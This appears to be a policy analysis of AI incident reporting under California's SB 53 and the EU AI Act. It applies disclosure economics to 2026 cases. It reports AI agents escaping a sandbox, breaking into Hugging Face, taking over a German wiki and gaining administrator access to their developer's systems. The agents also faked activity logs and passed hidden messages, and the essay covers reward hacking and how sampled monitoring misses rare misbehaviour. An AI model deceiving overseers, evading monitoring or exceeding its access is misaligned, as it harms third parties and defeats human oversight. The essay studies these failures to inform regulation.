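Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so the cost of reporting, C, may be far below the cost of a public disclosure. It is still above zero because the attorney general may see the report and decide to investigate.

The chance of exposure depends heavily on the type of incident. An AI agent that breaks into another company leaves a victim with logs and a reason to investigate. When a model deceives its developer during internal use, which is the fourth kind of incident in SB 53, there may be no evidence outside the company. A developer that considers only the consequences for itself will therefore tend to report incidents that outsiders could discover and conceal the rest. Its silence is better evidence that nobody attacked a hospital than that no model deceived the developer's engineers.

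High filing costs also make silence less informative. Suppose a developer finds 90% of incidents and judges 90% of those reportable. If it reports all of those, r is 0.81, and silence lowers a 30% prior probability of an incident to about 7.5%. Now suppose the cost of filing is spread evenly between zero and $10 million across incidents, while concealment has an expected cost of $5 million. Filing costs less than concealment for only half of the reportable incidents, so the developer reports only those. r falls to about 0.4, and silence lowers the same prior only to about 20%.

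### Firms that comply anyway

Many firms obey reporting laws without calculating whether doing so benefits them. Their lawyers file because the law requires it, their engineers feel a professional duty to disclose failures, and their managers worry about what a colleague might tell a reporter. If this describes most AI developers, the inequality predicts more concealment than actually occurs.

A company that files out of legal habit or professional duty does so whether or not C is larger than q(F + L). Fear of whistleblowers affects the calculation by raising q. If 20 people know about an incident and each has an independent 2% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. With 100 people it is about 87%. In the $5 million example, the losses needed to make filing worthwhile fall from $24 million to about $14 million with 20 insiders, and to under $5 million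 with 100. In practice the chances aren't independent, because colleagues share loyalties and a fear of dismissal, so the 33% and 87% figures are probably too high.

The evidence from AI companies is a few episodes from 2026, nearly all involving public disclosures or notices to victims, because reports to regulators are confidential. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI told 100 outside organizations its models had bypassed their security controls or otherwise affected their services. A company intent on hiding whatever it could would not have sent so many notices, but one that expected exposure might have, since several governments were already asking questions and each recipient could have searched its own logs.

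Other episodes suggest that developers don't always report promptly. The Australian government said OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* interview with OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. The delay alone doesn't show whether OpenAI knew about the breach and waited or was slow to discover it.

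The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that nobody was properly monitoring models during training. The warnings show professional concern, but they evidently did not lead to enough monitoring to prevent the breach. OpenAI later fired three safety employees over allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been its contact with two outside organizations during the internal reviews of the breach. The three dispute OpenAI's claim that they mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now think it riskier to talk to outsiders, which would lower q.

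This evidence can't settle the argument. To do that, a regulator would need to find incidents independently and then check which ones developers had reported. Until then, it has reason to expect some compliance from habit, but no basis for assuming that a developer will almost certainly report an incident it knows about.

### What followed OpenAI's disclosures

OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and it spent the rest of the year dealing with investigations, lawsuits and delays. Some of these had causes other than the announcement, but a rival deciding whether to disclose its own incident could easily blame the announcement for all of them.

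The first official demand came within two weeks, when fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). They needed to know whose agent it was to send that letter, and OpenAI had just told them. Someone else might have traced the agent eventually, because Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack and had gone to law enforcement. OpenAI's announcement certainly made the letter come sooner, but it is less clear whether silence would have prevented it.

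California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation by early September. The year before, he had cleared OpenAI's restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". A subpoena followed at the start of October and a lawsuit on November 16.

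The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers activities that harm a community at large. It doesn't cite SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. These claims belong in the inequality's L term. A developer can face a serious lawsuit over an incident even if the reporting law never required it to report it.

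The state drew some of its material from OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI claimed that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta uses that claim as evidence of gaps in monitoring. The claim is compatible with OpenAI's first statement, about anomalous activity, if its security team noticed the activity without understanding what it was. OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure Bonta then repeated at a press conference.

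Bonta's complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has worked constructively with Bonta's office. If a court finds that Bonta is right about the subpoenas, the case will show that a company can disclose one incident publicly and still be penalized for withholding information about others.

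The federal investigation is the clearest example of a burden that the disclosure didn't start. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was already investigating AI companies before OpenAI's July announcement. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), citing a source who spoke to Axios, reports that the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on October 14 and plans to make executives testify. The subpoenas cover security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing and privacy policies. OpenAI's disclosures may have influenced the questions. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the agency issued the subpoenas.

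Walker reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach at the end of September. Around the same time, Florida's attorney general, who had sued the company in June, before the July disclosure, asked a court for a temporary injunction. The new material in that request came from a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential incidents, some of them not yet public.

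### The training pauses

Delays to training may well have cost OpenAI more than its lawyers did, though it has published no figure. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

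OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the slowdown: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused work on Astra for the second reason on August 7.

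Both reasons would apply even to a company that had kept the breach secret, since it would still have a leaky test environment and a model that might be too dangerous to train in it. The company could have carried on anyway, and public attention probably made that harder. But a developer that attributes the whole pause to disclosure assumes it would otherwise have ignored the problem.

The same is true of the second round of delays, in late September. OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, and in the same week it reported another escape by its agents, the first since it had taken preventive measures. It also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in safety tests. Chen said that OpenAI had moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring. The delays and reduced training capacity resulted from making the models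 safer, and a developer that found the same faults in private would have needed much the same repairs.

| Consequence for OpenAI | Would it have happened without the July disclosure? |
|---|---|
| FTC investigation | Yes; it had already begun, though the questions might have differed |
| Letter from 15 attorneys general | Only if someone else had identified OpenAI |
| California investigation, subpoena and lawsuit | Only if someone else had identified OpenAI, and then probably with a charge of concealment added |
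| August training pauses | Probably in large part; OpenAI had security faults to fix and a separate worry about Astra |
| Halted release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably; the model had done poorly in safety tests |

The cost of disclosure is the difference between what OpenAI faced and what it would have faced if it had kept quiet. That difference includes some of the legal trouble, discounted by the chance that it would have come anyway. For the July breach that chance was high, since the victim had logs and the police had a complaint. If the chance of exposure (q) is 0.9, a developer with a $5 million filing cost should come forward if exposure would cost it more than about $4.6 million beyond the fine. OpenAI's decision to speak about Hugging Face is therefore weak evidence of what it, or anyone else, would do about an incident that left no outside witness.

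All these consequences followed a *public* disclosure. A confidential report would have brought no headlines and probably no private lawsuit. A developer that decides never to file because of what happened to OpenAI has overestimated the consequences of a confidential report, but its lawyers may still advise it not to file.

### What a developer gains by speaking first

The inequality has so far left out any benefits of disclosure. If disclosing first is worth B to the developer, it discloses when C − B < q(F + L). With B at $3 million in the original example, the developer discloses if the losses from exposure would exceed $9 million, down from $24 million.

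One benefit of reporting is some control over the story. Hugging Face announced the attack first, but OpenAI identified its own models before anyone else named them publicly. In August it published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), along with a technical report, a conference talk and a link to a review by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. An outside review gives readers more reason to believe an account than the company's word alone. The review didn't persuade California, which called OpenAI's public statements self-serving in its complaint.

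The other main benefit of reporting is trust. Duball reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said it was in the company's self-interest that people feel it is building AI safely. Lehane was talking about a safety pledge companies had made at the White House, but the same reasoning applies to disclosure. A company that discloses one incident may be more believable when it later says nothing else happened. It loses that credibility if more incidents keep emerging, as they did for OpenAI through August and September.

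These benefits come almost entirely from public disclosure. A confidential report can earn the regulator's trust, but it can't reassure customers, who never hear of it. A developer may therefore prefer to announce an incident publicly in its own words and argue that the law did not require a report.

#### Disclosure as advertising

Some critics think that AI companies gain by publicizing their models' misbehavior because a model that can hack sounds powerful. Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computing academic at Imperial College London, said that OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model's hacking abilities "conveniently serves as an ad for it". China's state news agency, Xinhua, which has its own interest in how American AI companies look, published the remark in *News Analysis* (2026). Earlier in the year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing"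 when Anthropic said a model was too good at finding software flaws for general release.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson suspects another commercial motive. According to Walker, Ferguson said AI firms are trying to frighten Americans into supporting regulation that would keep smaller competitors from catching up.

Seeking publicity is a poor explanation for OpenAI's July announcement as a whole. OpenAI admitted that it had failed to contain its own test, which harmed another company, and it could have demonstrated the same skill on a system whose owner had agreed to the attack. The publicity may still be real, even if no company sought it, because a customer who wants an AI system for security work would find it useful to know that a model broke into a well-defended company. The lawsuits and the damage to trust probably outweighed any advertising value, though nobody outside OpenAI can measure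 either.

The criticism is more persuasive as an explanation of which incidents companies describe in detail. An ingenious break-in makes the model look capable, whereas an agent flooding a small website with requests only makes its developer look careless. If publicity is part of B, developers will be more willing to disclose the ingenious incidents. They may also describe ordinary errors as feats of hacking. As a result, readers of public disclosures would overestimate how capable the models are and underestimate how often they cause ordinary problems.

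## What if the developer has not found the incident?

A developer can weigh the consequences of reporting an incident against those of hiding it only if it knows about the incident. If it doesn't know, its silence is honest but looks the same to a regulator as concealment.

Dye (1985) brought this problem into the theory of disclosure in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Dye asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but have no proprietary cost, since it wouldn't help competitors or change the firm's future earnings. One possible reason is that investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager with a bad one can pass as having none. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon extended the model in *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) and showed that managers can hide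 less as investors become more confident that the managers have information.

### How much bad news can hide

In this example, the products are the same as before, with quality equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and disclosure is free. Each seller has learned its own quality with probability d. A seller that hasn't learned it cannot prove its ignorance.

Two groups of sellers are now silent. A share 1 − d of all sellers know nothing, and their products are worth 0.5 on average. A share dt know that their quality is below the disclosure threshold t, and their products are worth t/2 on average. Buyers can't tell the groups apart, so they pay the average across both:

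price of a silent product = [(1 − d)/2 + dt²/2] / [(1 − d) + dt]

A seller exactly at the threshold gets t whether it discloses or not, so this price must equal t. Solving for t gives

t = √(1 − d) / [1 + √(1 − d)]

If d is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.41. Out of 1,000 sellers, 500 then don't know their quality and another 207 know that theirs is below 0.41. The average quality of those 707 sellers' products is 0.41, which matches the threshold. If d is 0.9, the threshold falls to about 0.24, and if every seller is informed, it falls to zero, which is complete unraveling.

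| Chance that a seller is informed (d) | Disclosure threshold | Silent sellers per 1,000 | Of these, uninformed | Of these, hiding bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 707 | 500 | 207 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 316 | 100 | 216 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

As more sellers become informed, those with bad news can hide a narrower range of it by seeming uninformed. A seller with quality 0.35 can hide when half of sellers are informed, but not when 90% are. The number of sellers hiding something hardly changes between those two cases, because more sellers have bad news to hide when 90% are informed. It falls a long way only when nearly everyone is informed.

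Buyers may also be able to find out whether a seller is informed. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, models this and finds that the threshold falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. It is therefore useful for a regulator to be able to check what a developer knew, even if the developer's own monitoring stays the same.

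#### The same excuse for an AI developer

Incident reporting differs from this market in two ways. Most silent developers may have had no incident, and there is no equivalent group among Dye's sellers. Also, a developer that hides an incident is trying to avoid a penalty, while Dye's seller wants a better price. But both can claim to have found nothing.

Under SB 53, the deadline runs from when the developer "discovers" the incident. If an unreported incident is exposed, the attorney general still has to show that the developer knew about it. In the earlier example, with a $5 million filing cost and a 20% chance of exposure, filing was worthwhile if exposure would bring losses of more than $24 million beyond the fine. Suppose the state can prove knowledge in only half of the cases that are exposed, and that the fine and the other losses follow only when it can. The chance of facing them drops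 to 10%, and the threshold for the other losses rises from $24 million to $49 million.

Not having found an incident is a weaker excuse for a developer with good monitoring. If a company is known to record everything its agents do and to check those records within a day, few people will believe that it overlooked a break-in for three months. A company with sparse records can plausibly say that it did, and this may be true.

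### The incentive not to look

The analysis so far assumes a fixed chance that the developer knows about an incident, but developers choose how hard they look. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite's *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) models a seller that decides whether to test its product, and buyers who can't see whether it did. In this model, a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing.

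Suppose first that the test is free and disclosure is voluntary. If buyers paid 0.5 for a product with no published result, a seller would gain by testing in secret. It could publish any result above 0.5 and charge more, or hide any result below 0.5 and still get 0.5. It would earn 0.625 on average, compared with 0.5 if it didn't test. Buyers can work this out, so they conclude that a silent seller has tested and disliked the result. Unraveling then leads every seller to test and disclose.

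Now suppose the law requires anyone who tests to disclose the result, and sellers obey it. Buyers then know that a silent seller hasn't tested, so they pay the average value, 0.5. A seller that tests gets a price equal to its result, which also averages 0.5. Testing gains the seller nothing on average, so even a tiny cost or a dislike of risk would deter it.

Less testing isn't always a loss. Steven Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) considers sellers who must pay to acquire information. When they can hide bad results, they spend too much on looking, partly for the chance to disclose only the good ones. A duty to disclose removes that motive. Sellers will still look for information that makes the product more useful, because buyers will pay more for a product they know how to use. For example, a buyer who learns that a house's basement floods can avoid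 keeping valuables there.

That last incentive is mostly missing for AI incidents. Nobody pays a developer extra for discovering that its agent disrupted a stranger's website, and the discovery mostly benefits others, as filing a report does.

The effect on a monitoring budget is easy to write down. Suppose a monitoring program costs M, is worth V to the developer through faults fixed and disasters avoided, and has a chance h of turning up a reportable incident that would cost C to file. With no duty to report, the developer runs the program if V > M. With a duty triggered by discovery, it runs the program if

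V > M + hC.

If h is 30% and C is $5 million, the duty adds $1.5 million to the expected cost of looking. It therefore stops only programs whose expected net benefit to the developer was less than $1.5 million. If filing cost $50 million, the duty would add $15 million and could stop many more.

#### Legal limits on ignorance

American courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that a fact probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. It is unclear whether a court would read "discovers" in SB 53 that way. If one did, an executive who ordered staff to stop searching the logs after a warning might meet both conditions, but a company that never built much of a system for finding incidents would probably meet neither.

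Under the European duty to "keep track of" serious incidents, a provider that doesn't look for them could be in breach even if nobody ever shows that it missed one. But a slow search still delays the report, because the Code of Practice's deadlines also start only when the developer becomes aware of the incident.

### Do developers monitor for their own reasons?

A good reply is that AI companies have much stronger reasons to watch their models than any reporting law gives them. A model that escapes could damage the company's own systems or leak its weights, and a model that cheats in training is a worse product.

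Anthropic's security spending in 2026 supports the reply. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring and paused most new product features. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, three months of their work cost $15 million, ten times the $1.5 million in the example above. A reporting duty costing $1.5 million would hardly have changed the company's decision.

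Anthropic also watches closely for reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. Reward hacking makes the product worse, so the company had a strong commercial reason to look for it.

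But according to the same account, the work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", where outside organizations test a model on their own systems. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but in general it had software review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Its models got into other people's computers during those evaluations. When an agent misbehaves during an outside test, the harm falls mainly on third parties, so one would expect a company's own reasons for monitoring to be near their weakest there.

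That pattern fits the theory, but it doesn't show that Anthropic avoided looking. The company blames a failure of operational security, and a busy security team could easily overlook an outside contractor's test setup for reasons unrelated to reporting laws. No public evidence shows that any AI developer has cut its monitoring to avoid filing reports. The evidence supports only the more modest conclusion that developers, for their own reasons, search some places thoroughly and others hardly at all. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that good security at headquarters extends to every test.

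#### What a sample misses

Reviewing a sample of transcripts usually finds common misbehavior but often misses rare misbehavior. In one case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

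If a reviewer had read only four of the 43 transcripts, chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one of the nine bad runs would have been about 62%. If only one run had gone wrong, the chance of picking it would have been about 9%. A developer that reads a tenth of its transcripts can expect to learn what its models do often, but it will miss most events that happen once, and the law can require it to report a single event.

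Reading every transcript doesn't guarantee detection either, because someone has to recognize what the record means. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the company didn't act on problems its software had found.

### Late and outside discovery in 2026

Several of the year's incidents came to light months after they happened, or because someone other than the developer noticed them. The most prominent was the Hugging Face breach, which the victim announced five days before OpenAI did. The less dramatic cases are better evidence about ordinary monitoring.

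#### The Philadelphia tip

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form, indicating it might have information about a killing, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7.

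Most of that time seems to have passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that the company discovered it more than two months after the model sent it. If so, Anthropic found the tip no earlier than September 18 and told the police within 19 days. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

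The tip did little damage. It had been marked as spam and never passed to a detective, and the police found it in their records only after Anthropic called. It wouldn't have been a reportable incident under SB 53, so Anthropic missed no deadline under that law. But it is a fair test of how quickly a developer notices a single odd act by an agent on a website that nobody was watching. If a reportable incident took as long to find, California's 15-day reporting period would start more than two months late, and a regulator reviewing July at the end of September would not yet have a report of it.

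An outside victim makes exposure more likely only if the victim realizes that something happened and can tell who did it. Hugging Face could tell that something had happened but needed OpenAI to identify who did it. The Philadelphia police had the false tip on file all along, but they didn't realize that there had been an incident or know that an AI model had written the tip.

#### Transluce and the government websites

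Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found traces of AI agents on government websites. It reported that agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the Library and Archives Canada website on May 28 and June 9, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Transluce told the Canadian government on September 28, four months after the first attempt. The government said it had seen no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

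Transluce wouldn't confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI. It said only that the tactics matched earlier activity it had traced to the company, from around the same time. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials.

ABC News also reports that OpenAI and Transluce announced separate findings on the same day in September. OpenAI said its agents had used the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways, reaching only public information. Transluce, a lab with no access to OpenAI's logs, said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI's announcement did not include that attempt. OpenAI may already have known about it, or may have been about to find it, since its review was still going on.

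Outside researchers and developers have different evidence. Transluce could see suspicious behavior but had to guess where it came from. OpenAI could check its own records, but it had to know what to look for among an enormous number of agent actions. A developer can use Transluce's reports to decide where to search, and once it has received them, it can no longer plausibly claim ignorance.

#### OpenAI's 100 notices

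OpenAI's review of its agents' internet use grew from a small number of cases in late July to the 100 notices it had sent to outside organizations by September 30. Duball gives the criteria: OpenAI sent a notice if its models had got past an organization's security controls, if they "may have impaired" access to an online service, or if their misaligned activity had otherwise harmed an outside website or service. ("Misaligned" means that a model acted against its developer's intentions.)

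These notices are not a count of reportable incidents. Several could stem from one episode, and "may have" covers cases where OpenAI wasn't sure that anything had gone wrong. Slowing down a website for an hour would also fall far below California's threshold of harm. Still, OpenAI went from a handful of cases to 100 organizations in about ten weeks by searching old records, so its routine monitoring had evidently not caught, or not escalated, much of what its agents were doing at the time. The public could therefore infer almost nothing from OpenAI's silence about these organizations before July.

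#### A second search

Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its evaluation logs in July and found three cases of unauthorized access. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth, which dated from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the July search had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access.

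Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding the four known incidents again is some evidence that the search worked, but a search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident. The result makes Anthropic's later silence about break-ins during evaluations much more informative than its silence in June, when nobody had looked, but it doesn't show that the search catches nearly every incident.

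### An outside judgment of monitoring

A regulator would like to know a developer's detection rate directly. The closest public substitute is METR's October review of one part of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low. In that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, mainly because they thought the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

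They were much less satisfied with the evidence. They wrote that the risk report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and didn't test the monitoring themselves, so they give no detection rate. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and METR says none of its conclusions were changed. The review's criticism is more believable because Anthropic could have blocked it. A favorable review published under the same terms would deserve less weight, because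 readers couldn't rule out that the company had blocked a harsher one.

The review gives a regulator reason to doubt the high detection rates in the earlier examples. With detection, judgment and filing all at 90%, r was about 0.73, and silence lowered a 30% prior to about 10%. If an equally honest developer finds only half of its incidents, while judgment and filing stay at 90%, r is about 0.41 and silence lowers the same prior only to about 20%.

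### Flags that nobody has read

Developers' software has flagged many events that no person has examined, so any incidents among them have been neither entirely missed nor found. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were going through tens of thousands of episodes. Many of these came from tests meant to provoke misbehavior, so the number of real incidents could be small.

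Sorting 20,000 flagged episodes at half an hour each would still take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. A team of 60 could finish in a month, but that is twice California's 15-day limit if the deadline runs from the day the software raised the flag. SB 53 doesn't say whether a developer "discovers" an incident on that day, when an engineer first reads the transcript, or when a lawyer concludes that the event was serious. A developer that prefers the last reading can know about a problem for months and still consider it undiscovered.

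## What if the developer decides whether an event counts?

A developer that has found an incident still has to decide whether the law requires a report. Some of these decisions are easy, as with the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police. In other cases, two careful lawyers could disagree.

In the easy cases, the regulator receives no report because the legislature chose a definition that excludes the event. In the hard cases, the lack of a report depends on how one company interprets a few words.

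### The Hugging Face incident under SB 53

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face falls clearly outside three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident, and arguably inside the other.

Two of the categories, unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control, require a death or injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but that injured no one.

The catastrophic harm category comes closer because it covers cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, but the known harm was far below the law's minimum of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

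The remaining category, deception, is the only one that doesn't require harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) examined its conditions and found it "far from clear" whether they were met.

The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, so one could argue that the agents had simply used every available means to solve the task. In late August, METR's independent report found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking a log deceives whoever reads it, so this condition now looks met.

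The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the break-in as excluded because it began in a safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and their reading fits the law's wording better. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

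The last condition, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy, is that the deception demonstrates a "materially increased catastrophic risk". A lawyer could argue that this incident meets the condition or that it doesn't. Stealing test answers is far less serious than causing 50 casualties, but hundreds of agents coordinated an attack for two and a half days, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control.

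### California's answer

California decided the incident didn't qualify. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its detailed account of the attack, and before METR's findings about the faked logs were public. The state may have had other information, but the case for a report looked weaker on August 10 than it did by the end of the month.

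If the state is right, OpenAI could lawfully say nothing to California about an attack that led the attorney general to sue it four months later. The same may be true of other incidents. Xinhua reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. The attorney general learned of the rest by asking. Some may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have reported others confidentially. But a regulator that relied on reports alone could have heard about none of them, even if the company had fully complied with the law.

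State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames the governor's 2024 veto of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that he told Mission Local would have covered the incident. SB 1047 supports his claim in that it would have required developers to report a model's autonomous misbehavior or a critical failure of their controls without waiting for an injury. But the event still had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether the incident counted under that law too. In July, before this criticism, Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law. The governor's office responded to the criticism by saying that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

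#### A different answer in Europe

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the same break-in, according to Herbosch (2026), who argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act. Whether OpenAI had a duty to report it is open to dispute. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55 applies once a developer has put a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one that it never released.

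The German wiki in that headline is a harder case. OpenAI's agents took over the dormant website for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another. Nothing was stolen, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission anyway, although neither has explained which obligation the report fell under. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover this incident either. Someone who saw only California's files might therefore think OpenAI had few incidents, if any, that spring and summer, even though it had reported this one to the Commission.

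#### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. Like the EU's duty to keep track of incidents, this change would make it harder for a developer to claim it didn't know about one.

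OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrow. The conduct must be capable of both getting past a third party's security controls and compromising that party's confidential information. The definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in but leave out much else that went wrong in 2026.

| Event | SB 53 as it stands | OpenAI's proposed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to the state | Covered |
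| Agents take over a dormant German wiki | Not covered, according to Mission Local | Probably not, since nothing confidential was at stake |
| Agents gain administrator access to OpenAI's own systems | Only if the deception category applies | Not covered, since there was no third party |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Not covered | Not covered |

The California attorney general's complaint describes the attack on OpenAI's own systems. It's a strange event to leave out, because an agent with that much access to its developer's network may be able to switch off the monitoring that would reveal its next attack. OpenAI also asked the state to strengthen protections against models that get around internal security, but a regulator can't tell from a security standard when the security has failed.

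OpenAI may have more than one motive. An expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggested that the new rules could burden smaller competitors that can't easily absorb the cost. OpenAI had already begun paying for much of this monitoring. Whatever OpenAI's motives, the amendment would make a lack of reports about break-ins at other companies more informative, but not a lack of reports about trouble inside a developer.

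### Words that call for judgment

Arnold and Llerena find that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so the same uncertainties arise in all three states. The European definition has uncertainties of its own.

| Wording | Where it applies | What the developer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "Deceptive techniques" | The three states | Has an agent deceived its developer if it gets around a control without hiding it? |
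| "Designed to elicit this behavior" | The three states | Does a hacking test cover deception that nobody was testing for? |
| "Materially increased catastrophic risk" | The three states | Increased from what level, and by how much? |
| "Materially contribute" | California's definition of catastrophic risk | How much of the harm came from the model and how much from other software? |
| "Directly or indirectly leads to" | EU | How long can the chain from model to harm be? |

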